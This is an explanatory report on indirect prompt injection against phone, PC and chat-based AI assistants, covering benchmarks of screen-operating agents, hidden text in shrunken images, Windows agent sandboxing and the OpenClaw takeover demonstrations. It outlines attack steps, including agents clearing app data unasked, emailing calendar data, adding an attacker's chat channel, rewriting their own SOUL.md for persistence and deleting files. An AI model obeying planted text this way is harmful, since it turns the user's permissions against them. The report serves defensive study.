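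The wording of a confirmation question matters as much as its timing. The question has to show the values the tool will receive, and the code should take them from the tool request because the model could describe them falsely. Apple's sample code for the tea order calls a function that asks the user to confirm, but passes it no details of the order. The presenters told developers to replace this function with their own. If the replacement also received no details, it might ask only "Order tea?", and a user who wanted tea would agree without learning that planted text had changed the quantity.

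The session does not cover confirmation questions that Siri asks aloud. Yair's attack on Gemini worked because planted text shaped what the driver heard, and Apple does not say whether Siri's model or fixed code writes these questions. This will matter more as Siri AI moves into speakers, where the user has no written question to check. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27.3 upgrades Siri AI in ways you may not like* describes running a smart home as one purpose of the HomePod mini 2.

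### No published security test

No researcher appears to have published a security test of Siri AI by the start of December 2026. In June, Scientific American wrote that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in the wild. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests after the release, but he was testing what Siri could do for its user, not whether a stranger's text could redirect it.

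The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that Siri AI is safe. Researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. RSAC published its attack about six months after telling Apple, and SafeBreach waited more than nine months after reporting the notification attack to Google. On RSAC's timetable, a flaw reported the week iOS 27 came out would become public around March 2027.

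## Assistants that read the screen and tap for the user

The assistants described so far act through tools that developers have to write in advance. A newer kind of assistant can use apps without such tools by reading the screen and tapping on it, as a person would. Gemini has been able to do this in some Android apps since March 2026.

### The loop of a screen-operating assistant

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking JARVIS*, describe the work of such an assistant as repeated rounds of perception, reasoning and action. If a user asks for a ride to the airport, each round runs like this:

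1. Software on the phone captures the screen. It takes a screenshot, reads the element tree (a structured list of the buttons, fields and text on the screen), or does both.
2. The model receives the capture together with the user's request.
3. The model outputs one action, such as a tap on the destination field.
4. The software performs the tap, using permissions from the operating system. The app responds, and the next round starts with the changed screen.

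The assistant chooses from a short list of actions that is the same for every app. *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use*, Schmid's guide for developers, includes dragging, pressing a key, going back and waiting among the actions. The model gives each position as two numbers between 0 and 999, and ordinary code converts them into a point on the phone's screen. These actions let an assistant operate an app even if its makers never provided a tool for the assistant to use.

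This flexibility makes its requests harder to check. Ordinary code can recognise a tool request such as "delete event" and ask the user first, but a request to tap a certain point gives only the location, not the effect of the tap. In *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python*, Schmid prints a session in which Gemini opened a browser to play the word game Wordle. Each tap came with a short description, such as opening a new tab, but the model wrote that description, so planted text could distort it too.

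A single screenshot can also mix content from many sources, such as the app's own buttons, an advert, a seller's product description, a stranger's chat message and a photo with words in it, and the image doesn't show who wrote what. Most of this content is untrusted. The assistant can't just ignore pop-ups, because it often has to close them. In the Wordle session, Gemini had to close two pop-ups that covered the game board before it could play.

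Liu and colleagues asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to delete one recipe from a recipe app, and they changed the text on the screen to say that the task was infeasible. The agent took this to mean that the app was broken. It opened the phone's settings and cleared all the app's data without asking the user, which deleted every recipe. The planted text had not mentioned the settings. An assistant limited to a "delete recipe" tool could not have cleared the app's data.

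### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

An image can also carry instructions that the user can't see. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but contain readable text when shrunk. Many AI systems shrink large images before passing them to the model, so the model receives the hidden text.

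Shrinking an image means calculating each new pixel from several old ones. In one common method, bicubic interpolation, each new pixel comes from a block of 16, some weighted much more than others. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten only the most heavily weighted pixels in a dark part of the picture, where the changes are hard to notice at full size. In the small version, those pixels turn the background red, and the letters, which the attacker left dark, stand out against it.

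The attacker has to know how the target system shrinks images. There are three main methods, and software libraries implement each slightly differently. The researchers identified the method from how the system distorted test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and then prepared a picture for that method.

Trail of Bits reports that the attack worked on five Google products or interfaces: the Gemini CLI (an assistant that programmers run from the command line), Vertex AI running a Gemini model, Gemini's website, Gemini's programming interface, and Google Assistant on an Android phone. It also worked on Genspark, another company's AI product. The Vertex AI Studio website showed users the full-size picture but sent the model the small one, so even a careful user could not have seen the text.

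The article describes only one case of stolen data. A user uploaded a picture to the Gemini CLI, and text hidden in it made Gemini email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Gemini sent the email through Zapier, a service that connects apps. The researchers had used Zapier's default configuration, which told the Gemini CLI to approve every tool call without asking the user. If confirmation had been switched on, the user would have had a chance to stop the email.

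For the other products, the article shows or states that the hidden text reached the model. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a later talk at Black Hat Europe 2025, also claims unauthorised tool calls on Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark, but does not list what those calls obtained. The talk extended the idea to audio and other processing that changes an input before the model receives it.

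Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users the version the model will receive. In its view, the strongest defence is to prevent text inside an image from starting a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation.

None of these demonstrations involved an assistant that takes its own screenshots. Trail of Bits expected phones to be more vulnerable because their software more often forces images to a fixed size, but left that question to future research. A stranger's photo inside an app would probably be harder to prepare than an uploaded file, because the attacker would have to predict how the phone resizes the photo to fit the screen and how the assistant's software may then shrink the whole screenshot. Visible text is an easier way to attack an assistant that operates the screen, and it is what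 most researchers have tested.

### How often research agents follow planted text

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often phone-operating agents follow instructions in text written by a stranger. Each is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The researchers ran the tasks in emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. All of the agents were research set-ups rather than shipped assistants, though some used commercial models such as Gemini.

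| Benchmark | What the researchers tested | Size | Planted content | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard, July 2025 | Seven agents, mostly running on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini | 58 tasks, 8 apps | Altered text inside apps | 28.8% on average for text written by people |
| GhostEI-Bench, October 2025 | Eleven combinations of model and agent software | 110 cases, 14 apps | Mostly pop-up windows and fake SMS alerts | 16.4% for GPT-5, 40% to 56% for the rest |
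| MobileWorldSafety, August 2026 | Six models | 142 tasks, 13 apps | Emails, messages, posts, web pages, files and tool results | 40.4% to 66.9% |
| MobileProbe, November 2026 | Three agents, two of them running on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 cases, 12 apps | Text inside apps and fake dialog boxes | 6.8% to 34.5% for ready-made text, 85.1% to 86.3% for adapted text |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies count different things as a success. Liu and colleagues, who built AgentHazard, tried to make agents click something, leave the current screen or stop the task early. The clicks did no damage in the test, so their figure measures how easily text diverts an agent and is only weak evidence of how often an attacker could steal something. Text that just said "click here" misled the agents into clicking 7.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.2% for text that tied the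 click to the user's task.

In tests of individual steps on screenshots of popular commercial apps, agents that could see the screenshot followed planted text more often. GPT-4o followed it in 29% of cases when it received only the element tree, and in 44% when it also received the screenshot. The same model was better at ordinary tasks with the screenshot, so a developer who withheld it would make the assistant less useful.

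In 75 of the 110 test cases in *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), a pop-up window or fake text message interrupted the agent. Another 24 cases were harmful requests from the user, which are not prompt injection, and 11 tested whether the agent mishandled private information already on the phone. The published rate combines all three kinds. Interruptions fooled the agents most often, so the rate for injected content alone is probably higher.

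Android also makes many of these interruptions harder for a real attacker to produce. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes pop-up windows over other apps from its tests because displaying them requires a special permission that Android does not grant by default. It also excludes notifications because they disappear quickly and have room for only a little text.

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions planted in emails, text messages, social media posts, web pages, calendar events and documents. They require no special permission, because they arrive the way ordinary content does. Gemini 3 Pro followed them most often, in 66.9% of the runs in which it reached them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 47.5%. These figures include attacks that only partly succeeded. Instructions in tool results worked least often on every model.

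Gemini 3 Pro was also the best at getting through the apps. MobileWorldSafety gives some support to the idea that more capable assistants are easier to attack. Within the Gemini 3 family, the smaller Flash model was less vulnerable than Pro, and Flash followed planted text more often when it reasoned at length before acting (57.9% compared with 51.2%). In GhostEI-Bench, however, GPT-5 completed the most tasks and was also the hardest to mislead, so general ability alone doesn't determine how an assistant handles planted text.

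MobileWorldSafety also tested a warning in the developer's instructions telling the agent that content on the phone was untrusted. The success rate of attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model fell from 51.6% to 37.0%, but much of the improvement came from the agent giving up. The number of runs in which it resisted the attack but failed to finish the user's task rose from 2 to 20.

MobileProbe casts doubt on low scores in tests of this kind. Jin and colleagues first took ready-made attack text from AgentHazard and GhostEI-Bench and fitted it to new tasks, and it worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6.8% of the time. When they adapted the text to each task and revised it after failures, with at most 15 attempts per task, the rate rose to 85.1%. MobileWorldSafety reports a rate of 66.9% for the older Gemini 3 Pro, but it used text written for its own tasks, which probably explains more of the gap between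 66.9% and 6.8% than any improvement in the newer model.

The position of the injected text also matters. When a human expert chose in advance where to put it, the agents took routes that never reached it in 12% to 23% of tasks. A benchmark that counts those runs as safe overstates how well the agents resist attacks.

The 85.1% figure assumes that the attacker can watch the agent at work before choosing the text, as Jin and colleagues could. A stranger can't watch the victim's phone, but can rehearse on their own phone if the victim uses the same assistant. Users may also fail to notice these attacks. When the attacker wanted to steal or alter data and Gemini could normally do the user's task, Gemini still finished that task in 68.1% of the successful attacks.

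### Gemini's screen automation on Android

Google announced its own screen-operating feature in February 2026, in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026). The user can ask Gemini to order food or book a ride, then do something else on the phone while Gemini works through the app. Google calls the feature screen automation and still described it as a beta in June.

Gemini task automation works only in apps that Google has approved. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, reports that it began in March with six apps: Uber, Lyft, Uber Eats, DoorDash, Grubhub and Starbucks. He later found the full list, which Google sends to phones from its servers. On 12 November the list had 114 apps on the public version of Android 17, with 20 more on a test version. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, which proves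 who issued the app, so a modified copy of an approved app doesn't qualify.

A listed app may not work with the feature. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on the list, but Gemini could not yet operate them directly. Most of the apps Google has promoted are for food, groceries, travel and shopping. If an app has a direct connection to Gemini, Gemini uses that instead of the screen.

The feature's availability also depends on the phone and the country. It started on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 in the United States and on the S26 in South Korea. Singh (2026) reports in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* that the Pixel 11 has had it since launch and that a November update brought it to Pixel 10 owners in India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Some other recent Samsung phones support it.

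Gemini runs the app it is controlling in a virtual window on the phone, separate from what the user has open. Google says that this gives Gemini access to a limited set of apps and "not the rest of your device." 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits* reports that cloud processing determines where the phone scrolls, taps and types. A notification lets the user open the window, watch the taps, take over or stop the task.

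Singh had to give permission for each app the first time Gemini used it. He and Siddiqui both found that Gemini filled the basket and then stopped, leaving the user to check the order and pay.

Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes two situations in which Gemini pauses for the user. Gemini may ask the user to take control when a task requires a password or payment details, or involves creating an account, signing in or completing a purchase. It "aims to" ask for confirmation before it sends a message, for example to a driver, or changes a detail such as the delivery address.

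This wording is weaker than the rule about approved apps, which is a deterministic control. Google does not specify whether ordinary code or the model decides when to pause. If the model decides, planted text might cause it to skip the pause.

Google warns on its help page that content in an app may contain instructions the user can't see, which could make Gemini place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address or send messages through the app's chat. It says its safeguards don't guarantee protection against every risk, calls monitoring the most important protection and holds users responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google says it is building new safeguards into Android against prompt injection and compares them with those in its Chrome browser.

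The advice to monitor conflicts with Google's promotion of the feature as leaving people free to keep using their phone. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps*, which found similar warnings in a test version of the Google app, made the same objection. Someone who watches every tap in the small window saves little effort over ordering the food themselves.

### Where the benchmarks may not carry over

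None of the four studies tested Google's feature, and several of the feature's restrictions would block attacks that worked in the emulators. The fake dialog boxes in MobileProbe, which made up 39 of the 83 cases and were the most successful type, came from modified copies of apps. A user would have to install these copies from outside the official store, and Google's certificate check should exclude them.

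The separate window probably also helps against the interruptions in GhostEI-Bench. A text message alert on the main screen would not normally appear in a window that shows only a taxi app, although Google's public descriptions don't say so explicitly. The app's own pop-ups and adverts would still appear.

Attacks through emails and private messages worked well in MobileWorldSafety, but they matter less while Gemini mostly operates shopping and travel apps. That could change, because Google's list of apps already includes Slack, Teams and Outlook. Even shopping apps show text written by strangers, including product descriptions, restaurant names and reviews. Liu and colleagues warn that a dishonest seller could write a description that steers an agent towards a purchase.

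Stopping before payment limits what such a seller could gain, because the user still sees the basket. But a more expensive product or a larger quantity is easy to overlook, as with the data poisoning that Apple's presenters described. A message to a driver has no checkout page where the user can review it, so if Gemini failed to ask before sending one, private details from the task could reach a stranger before the user looked at the screen.

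The emulator tests also left out any filters Google places around its model, so the real feature may resist attacks better than the same model did in the studies. But an attacker could adapt text to it, as Jin and colleagues did. At launch, according to 9to5Google, a free account allowed five requests a day and AI Pro, the cheaper of Google's two highest plans, allowed 20, so an AI Pro account would have covered MobileProbe's maximum of 15 attempts on a task within one day.

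## Assistants with access to a whole computer: Windows agents and OpenClaw

Gemini's screen automation works only in one approved app in one window, but ordinary programs on a personal computer have much more freedom. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that a Windows program inherits the permissions of the person who starts it, and so does any command it runs. An AI assistant that runs this way can open every file its owner can open. Microsoft has tried to avoid that by giving AI agents on Windows their own account. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that spread in early 2026, normally runs with its owner's permissions.

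### A second user on the same PC

Microsoft presented its design for Windows agents in October 2025, together with Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows apps. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Copilot Actions runs under an agent account separate from the user's. The agent account is a standard account, so it lacks an administrator's power to change the whole system.

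The account matters because Windows uses accounts to decide who may open a file. If planted text makes the agent request a file its account can't open, Windows blocks the request, whatever the model outputs. This control is deterministic and much older than language models. The agent is still a confused deputy, but an attacker has fewer permissions to misuse.

Each agent also works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so it can use apps in the background while the owner does something else. Microsoft says the workspace limits what the agent can see of the owner's desktop, so a stranger's chat message on the owner's screen should stay out of the agent's context. Microsoft chose a session because it uses fewer resources than a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. But a session isolates the agent less, because the agent and its owner share one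 copy of Windows.

All of this requires a setting that is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the PC.

### What the agent account can open

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the setting, lists six folders in the owner's profile that an agent can ask to use: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the setting gave agents permission to read and change all six. Since an update in December 2025, Windows has asked the owner first. For each agent, the owner can choose to always allow access, have Windows ask every time, or never allow it.

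Those choices apply to all six folders together, so someone who wants an agent to sort holiday photos must also give it access to Documents, which may contain tax returns.

The rest of the profile is off limits unless the owner grants access. Windows Latest (2025) expected this to keep agents out of the places where Windows and other programs store passwords and private data. Outside the profile, an agent can open any folder that is open to every account on the PC, such as the public folders, and by default it can use any app installed for all users.

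The six folders still hold much of the data an attacker would want. They also expose the agent to untrusted content, since files from email and the web are usually saved in Downloads. An agent with write access could delete or alter documents, or leave a harmful program on the Desktop. If the owner then opened that program, it would run with the owner's rights, and the separate account would no longer protect them. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this last step against Copilot Actions, but it follows from the permissions.

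Microsoft's page describes limits on files and apps but none on the network. An agent that reads a stranger's PDF and a private spreadsheet in the same session may therefore have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

### Approvals, logs and Microsoft's warning

Microsoft's goal is for users to approve every request for their data and every action an agent takes, but the option to always allow access already departs from that. The other principles on the page are also aims rather than guarantees. For example, agents should show the steps of a plan for the user to approve, and Windows should be able to check their activity against a log that reveals tampering.

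The separate account makes logs more useful, because Windows can record the agent's actions under a different name from the owner's. Microsoft (2025) announced in November that company administrators could follow agents' actions with their usual event-log tools and turn the agent features on or off by policy. An administrator can see from such a log that the agent deleted a file, but not whether the owner's request or a sentence in a PDF led the model to do it.

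On the same support page, Microsoft warns about indirect prompt injection, which it calls cross-prompt injection. Malicious content in a document or an app's interface "can override agent instructions" and lead to data theft or malware installation, according to the page. Microsoft recommends that people understand the security implications before they enable an agent. So Microsoft expected some attacks to get through to the model, and the account and workspace are there to limit the damage.

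### Execution Containers

In June 2026 Microsoft extended the idea to other companies' agents with a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), introduced in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). The developer writes a policy listing the files and network addresses an agent's code may use, and the operating system enforces it. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* gives the example of an agent that edits a website. The policy can let the agent change the project's files but not read the owner's personal documents, and the agent can't rewrite the policy.

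MXC offers several kinds of container:

- A process container is the lightest. It suits short pieces of code that the model has just written.
- A session container resembles the agent workspace, with its own account, desktop and clipboard.
- A Linux container runs tools made for Linux on a Windows PC.
- A micro-VM is a small virtual machine for riskier work, and it is still experimental. Microsoft's reason for adding it was research showing that language models are getting better at escaping lighter forms of containment.

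Microsoft published the code, so outsiders could see how the containers work. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, found that a session container has Windows create a new user account for the agent. Because this account is separate from the owner's, by default it cannot access the owner's profile, personal settings, encrypted secrets or sign-in credentials. The developer has to share each folder the agent needs.

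He also found an emergency patch for folder permissions. When a developer shared a folder, Windows passed the permission down to everything inside it, so sharing the top of a drive would have exposed nearly all of it. Microsoft had added a filter that drops requests to share the top of a drive, but comments in the code list other ways of writing a path that the filter would miss. The danger comes mostly from careless developers, because planted text reaches the agent after the developer has set the policy, which would normally be too late to ask for more folders.

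The June preview came with a warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Microsoft uses "security boundary" to mean a barrier that it commits to fixing if someone gets through it. It also warned developers that its tools sometimes generated policies that were too permissive. By contrast, Microsoft's October 2025 announcement said that the agent workspace relies on recognised security boundaries that the company will defend, and its guide to Windows security repeated this.

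MXC became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, already supported it. The release did not include company-wide identity controls to separate an agent's activity from an employee's, or tools for administrators to impose their own rules, both of which Microsoft left for later.

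Agents that support MXC can have quite different levels of protection, because a container has three modes. In enforcement mode, Windows blocks anything the policy forbids. In learning mode, it also records the blocked attempts. In permissive mode, it records forbidden operations but allows them, so that a developer can see what the agent needs. If a developer shipped an agent in permissive mode, its policy would block nothing, although Windows' other protections would still apply.

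Developers also decide how much of the agent runs inside a container. Microsoft's developer page *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a programming agent that runs in the user's own session, while its tool calls and the code it writes can run in containers. Anything that runs outside a container has the user's rights.

The agent workspace's design is sound in principle, since separate accounts have kept human users of the same PC apart for decades. But by the start of December 2026, no researcher appeared to have published a test of attacks on it. Holmwood read the code of a related product and did not try to break it. In June, InfoQ (2026) described the MXC preview as early software that nobody should treat as a complete boundary.

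### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot, is a program that people install on their own computer or server and leave running. Its owner gives it orders and gets replies through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. It can run commands, read and write files and browse the web. The owner chooses which company's language model it uses. According to the United Nations University, by April 2026 it had 363,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they indicate interest in the program rather than how many people run it.

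Three parts of OpenClaw's design matter for prompt injection. First, it acts with the permissions its owner gave it during set-up. OpenClaw's documentation says that sandboxing, which runs its tools in a restricted container, is off by default. If the owner turns it on, OpenClaw uses a container from Docker, a widely used tool for separating programs, unless the owner chooses something else.

OpenClaw also stores the assistant's long-term character in ordinary files. One of them, SOUL.md, sets the assistant's identity, tone and limits, and OpenClaw loads it into the context in every interaction. If the assistant can edit files, an attacker only needs to make it edit this one, whereas poisoning Gemini's memory required getting past the checks on a particular tool.

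Owners can also add skills, which are packages that let OpenClaw do new tasks. A built-in skill connects it to Google mail, calendars and documents, and a public marketplace, ClawHub, offers skills made by strangers. The Google skill brings in text from anyone who can send the owner an email or share a document with them. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* notes that OpenClaw processes such text in the same context as its owner's commands.

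### From a document to lasting control

The most complete published attack is Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, which Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*, reported on 4 February. The victim in the demonstration is an office worker who has installed OpenClaw on a Windows PC and connected it to the company's Slack and Google accounts. The attack runs like this:

1. The attacker sets up a Telegram bot, an automated chat account, and writes a document that begins like normal company text. Further down are the planted instructions.
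2. OpenClaw reads the document as part of a task for its owner.
3. Following the planted text, it adds a new chat connection to its own settings. The connection uses the attacker's bot and lists the attacker's account as one that may give orders.
4. The attacker receives a message that the connection works.
5. Through Telegram, the attacker asks for a list of the files on the victim's desktop. OpenClaw then sends the contents of files to a server the attacker controls and permanently deletes the originals.

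After step 3, the attacker no longer needs prompt injection. OpenClaw treats messages from the new chat as orders from a trusted sender, so a content classifier that looked for planted instructions would find none. The stranger's text only had to change one setting once, whereas in the calendar and notification attacks on Gemini, such text had to cause each harmful action.

Zenity then made the control harder to remove. It told OpenClaw to create a scheduled task in Windows that rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes. The new text directed the assistant to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server. If the owner found and deleted the Telegram connection, OpenClaw would still follow the attacker, and if the owner repaired SOUL.md, the task would overwrite it again within two minutes. Finally, OpenClaw downloaded and ran Sliver, a remote-control program that security testers and criminals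 both use, so uninstalling OpenClaw would no longer have removed the attacker's access.

Zenity published videos but reasonably withheld the planted text, and it gives no success rate. It names GPT-5.2 as an example of the model in use and says that using another model would make no significant difference, but it offers no comparison to support this. The phone benchmarks found wide differences between models. Zenity also sells security for AI agents. The demonstration is good evidence of what OpenClaw allowed once a model followed the planted instructions, but weaker evidence of how often a model would follow them.

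A second demonstration, by HiddenLayer, another AI security company, had a similar result. Instructions in a web page made OpenClaw write the attacker's orders into HEARTBEAT.md, another of its files, and then wait silently for commands from the attacker's server. According to MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, the page abused the control markers that OpenClaw uses to structure what the model reads. The calendar attack on Gemini had used fake markers for the same purpose. Neither of the OpenClaw demonstrations relied on a flaw in its code.

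### Software flaws and malicious skills

OpenClaw had other security problems at the same time, which MITRE's investigation distinguished from prompt injection. In one case, if the victim clicked a link, the attacker could take control through a chain of weaknesses in OpenClaw's server settings. The attacker could then switch off user confirmation and run commands directly on the computer. The attack would work however well the model resisted planted text.

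The United Nations University lists more problems from early 2026, including 135,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet and a critical flaw that let attackers run their own code. It also reports that 12% of the community skills on ClawHub contained malicious code. None of these numbers measures prompt injection.

| Problem | What the attacker relies on | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
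| Software flaw | An error in OpenClaw's code or settings | An update |
| Exposed copy | An owner who leaves it reachable from the internet | Closing off access |
| Malicious skill | An owner who installs it | Deleting the skill and undoing what it did |
| Indirect prompt injection | A model that obeys text it reads during a task | No complete remedy so far |

The rows can overlap. A skill may include written instructions for the model as well as code, and harmful instructions in a skill are also a form of prompt injection, although the owner has to install the skill first. Because OpenClaw normally runs with its owner's rights, the damage can be much the same in every row.

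### What the maintainers and others did

OpenClaw's maintainers made their clearest fix after a report from the security company Imperva. Chat apps send a shared contact card or location as a structured object with fields such as a name. OpenClaw turned these fields into plain text and put them in the same place as the user's message. An attacker could hide instructions in such an object, where the victim would not see them (Security Boulevard, 2026).

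The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 2026.4.23 moved contact names, other card fields and location labels into a separate channel for untrusted data. This corrects a mistake that made a stranger's words look like the owner's. But the model presumably still reads those words, and labeling them untrusted doesn't guarantee that it won't follow them. The change also doesn't address documents, which Zenity used to get in. Imperva found the same mistake in other personal assistants.

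Varonis, which had found the SearchLeak flaw in Copilot, tested whether an attacker needs hidden text. Its researchers built an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy, connected it to a Gmail inbox full of invented business mail and fake secrets, and ran four phishing simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They distinguish "agent phishing", a believable request in a normal message, from prompt injection, in which the instructions are hidden. The Hacker News sums up the finding as "a normal email is enough". The distinction is useful for designing filters, because a polite request for a file contains nothing odd to detect. It makes little difference to the owner, since the assistant follows a stranger's instructions in both cases.

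MITRE added the OpenClaw attacks to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which gives defenders a common description to work from. The United Nations University focused on organisations that want to share one installation. It points out that OpenClaw was built for a single user and by default puts all conversations into one context without isolation, so one colleague could see another's files and passwords for online services.

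At its developer conference in June 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenClaw's gateway, which connects the chat apps, and its node, which carries out actions on the PC, now "run contained" on Windows, "so your system stays secure". The containment was MXC, which Microsoft was telling developers that same week not to treat as a security boundary. Microsoft therefore promised more than the software did at the time. The contrast between the two designs also depends on how somebody installs OpenClaw, because it can run with its owner's full rights or inside a container.

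### What an injected instruction could reach

The table compares OpenClaw without a sandbox, an agent in Microsoft's agent workspace, and code in an MXC process container in enforcement mode.

| | OpenClaw without a sandbox | Agent workspace | MXC process container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the owner's account can open | Six folders if the owner agrees, plus folders open to all accounts | What the developer's policy allows |
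| Credentials on the PC | Those the owner's account can reach | The owner's are out of reach by default | Out of reach unless the policy exposes them |
| Network | Open in Zenity's demonstration | No limit in Microsoft's description | The policy can restrict it |
| The agent's own limits | The agent can change its settings | Windows holds the permissions | The agent can't change the policy |

The agent workspace would have limited the damage from Zenity's attack but not prevented it. The attacker first asked for files on the desktop, and Desktop is one of the six folders. If the owner had allowed access, the agent could still have copied those files to a server and deleted them. Sliver, if it ran at all, would have started under the agent's account, which can't access the owner's saved passwords. To get further, the attacker would have needed a flaw in Windows or help from the owner.

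A process container could have stopped the theft itself if its policy blocked unknown servers. Such a policy is harder to write for a general assistant than for a programming tool. A developer can predict that a programming agent needs one project folder and a few websites, but an assistant booking a holiday needs to visit sites that nobody listed in advance.

None of these barriers protects data that is not on the PC. If the owner connects an agent to an online mailbox, the agent has its own permission to read the mail. Planted text can make the agent misuse that permission even inside a container, as long as the container lets the agent reach the mail service. EchoLeak took company data from Copilot without touching anyone's files in Windows. If the owner's letters, photos and contacts are mostly online, the separate account protects the computer better than it protects that personal data.

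## What the cases share, and what operating-system access adds

In Zenity's test of OpenClaw, the attacker ended up in control of a Windows PC. In Miggo's test of Gemini, the attacker got a summary of one day's meetings. Both attacks began with text in a place where the assistant would read it during ordinary work. The main published cases compare as follows:

| Case | Entry point | What the user did | Permission used | Harm in the tests | What stopped it |
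|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's memory | Uploaded document | Asked for a summary, then typed "yes" | Saving facts about the user | False facts in later chats | No specific fix published, though Gemini later refused planted conditions |
| Gemini calendar invitations | Event title or email subject | Asked about events or email, then said "thanks" | Calendar, mail, home devices, opening apps | Boiler on, shutters up, live video, leaked meeting titles | Confirmations, address checks and a classifier |
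| Gemini notifications | Message preview | Asked for messages, then said "yes" | Notifications, home devices, opening addresses, memory | False messages, opened window, live video, false memory | An improved classifier |
| EchoLeak in Copilot | Email | Asked about a work topic | Company mail, files and chats | Private text sent to an outside server | Changes on Microsoft's servers |
| Gemini calendar leak | Event description | Asked about their schedule | Reading and creating events | Private meetings copied into an event that others could open | A change by Google, details unpublished |
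| Apple's on-device model | Text passed to the model | Nothing, because researchers called the model directly | None | An offensive sentence | Changes in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 |
| Gemini CLI and shrunken images | Picture | Uploaded it | Calendar and email, with approvals off | Calendar data emailed to the attacker | Nothing in the test, though approvals could have |
| Screen-operating research agents | Text in apps, emails and messages | Gave the agent a task | Screen capture and simulated taps | Wrong taps, stolen or altered data in emulators | In some runs, the model ignored the text |
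| OpenClaw | Document | Gave it a task that involved the document | The owner's full rights on the PC | Files stolen and deleted, remote control of the PC | Nothing by default |

Siri AI, Gemini's screen automation and Microsoft's agent workspace are missing because none of these attacks targeted them.

Apart from the Apple test, every case follows the pattern of Hardy's confused deputy. The user made an ordinary request, the assistant already had the permission it needed, and a stranger's text influenced how the assistant used that permission. No attacker had to steal a password or install a program first. The fixes that vendors described mostly changed the software around the model, such as filters and confirmation questions.

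### Seven stages of an attack

Brodt and colleagues reviewed thirty-six attacks and studies published between February 2023 and January 2026, and divided this kind of attack into seven stages. They adapted the idea from network security, where a "kill chain" describes a break-in as a series of steps that defenders can interrupt:

1. Initial access: planted text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past a restriction, usually by jailbreaking it.
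3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model find out what data and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives beyond a single response, either in a mailbox or calendar that the assistant will search again, or in the assistant's own memory.
5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, apps, users or devices.
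7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data or an open window.

Attackers can skip or merge stages. They don't need reconnaissance when they already know the product, as Nassi and colleagues did with Gemini. Command and control requires persistence, because an assistant that does not retain the planted text will not fetch new instructions.

Brodt and colleagues divide the calendar attack into five stages. The invitation gave the attacker access, the wait for "thanks" counted as privilege escalation, and the stored event counted as persistence. Gemini's phone permissions then allowed lateral movement, and the resulting harm was the fifth stage. They count four stages in EchoLeak because it stayed inside Copilot.

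All the cases in the table include the first and last stages, but the stages between are harder to match to the cases. Brodt and colleagues equate privilege escalation with jailbreaking, yet neither EchoLeak nor the calendar attack persuaded a model to do something it had learned to refuse. The calendar attack got around Google's rule about when Gemini could call a tool by waiting for the user's "thanks", and elsewhere in the paper Brodt and colleagues treat this as a way of evading defences during initial access. If privilege escalation doesn't count, the calendar attack has four stages and EchoLeak three. The clearest example of privilege escalation is RSAC's attack on Apple's model, which had to get a forbidden sentence past filters built to block it.

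The paper's definition of persistence is also easy to meet, because an email waiting in an inbox qualifies. A poisoned web page also stays online, and an assistant that returns to it will read the text again, but the 2023 attacks on Bing Chat through web pages are not counted as persistent. One of the paper's main findings is that attacks grew from two or three stages in 2023 to four or more in many later cases. (The abstract counts at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while the breakdown by year adds up to 22.) Some of that growth therefore probably reflects a move from web pages to mailboxes and shared documents.

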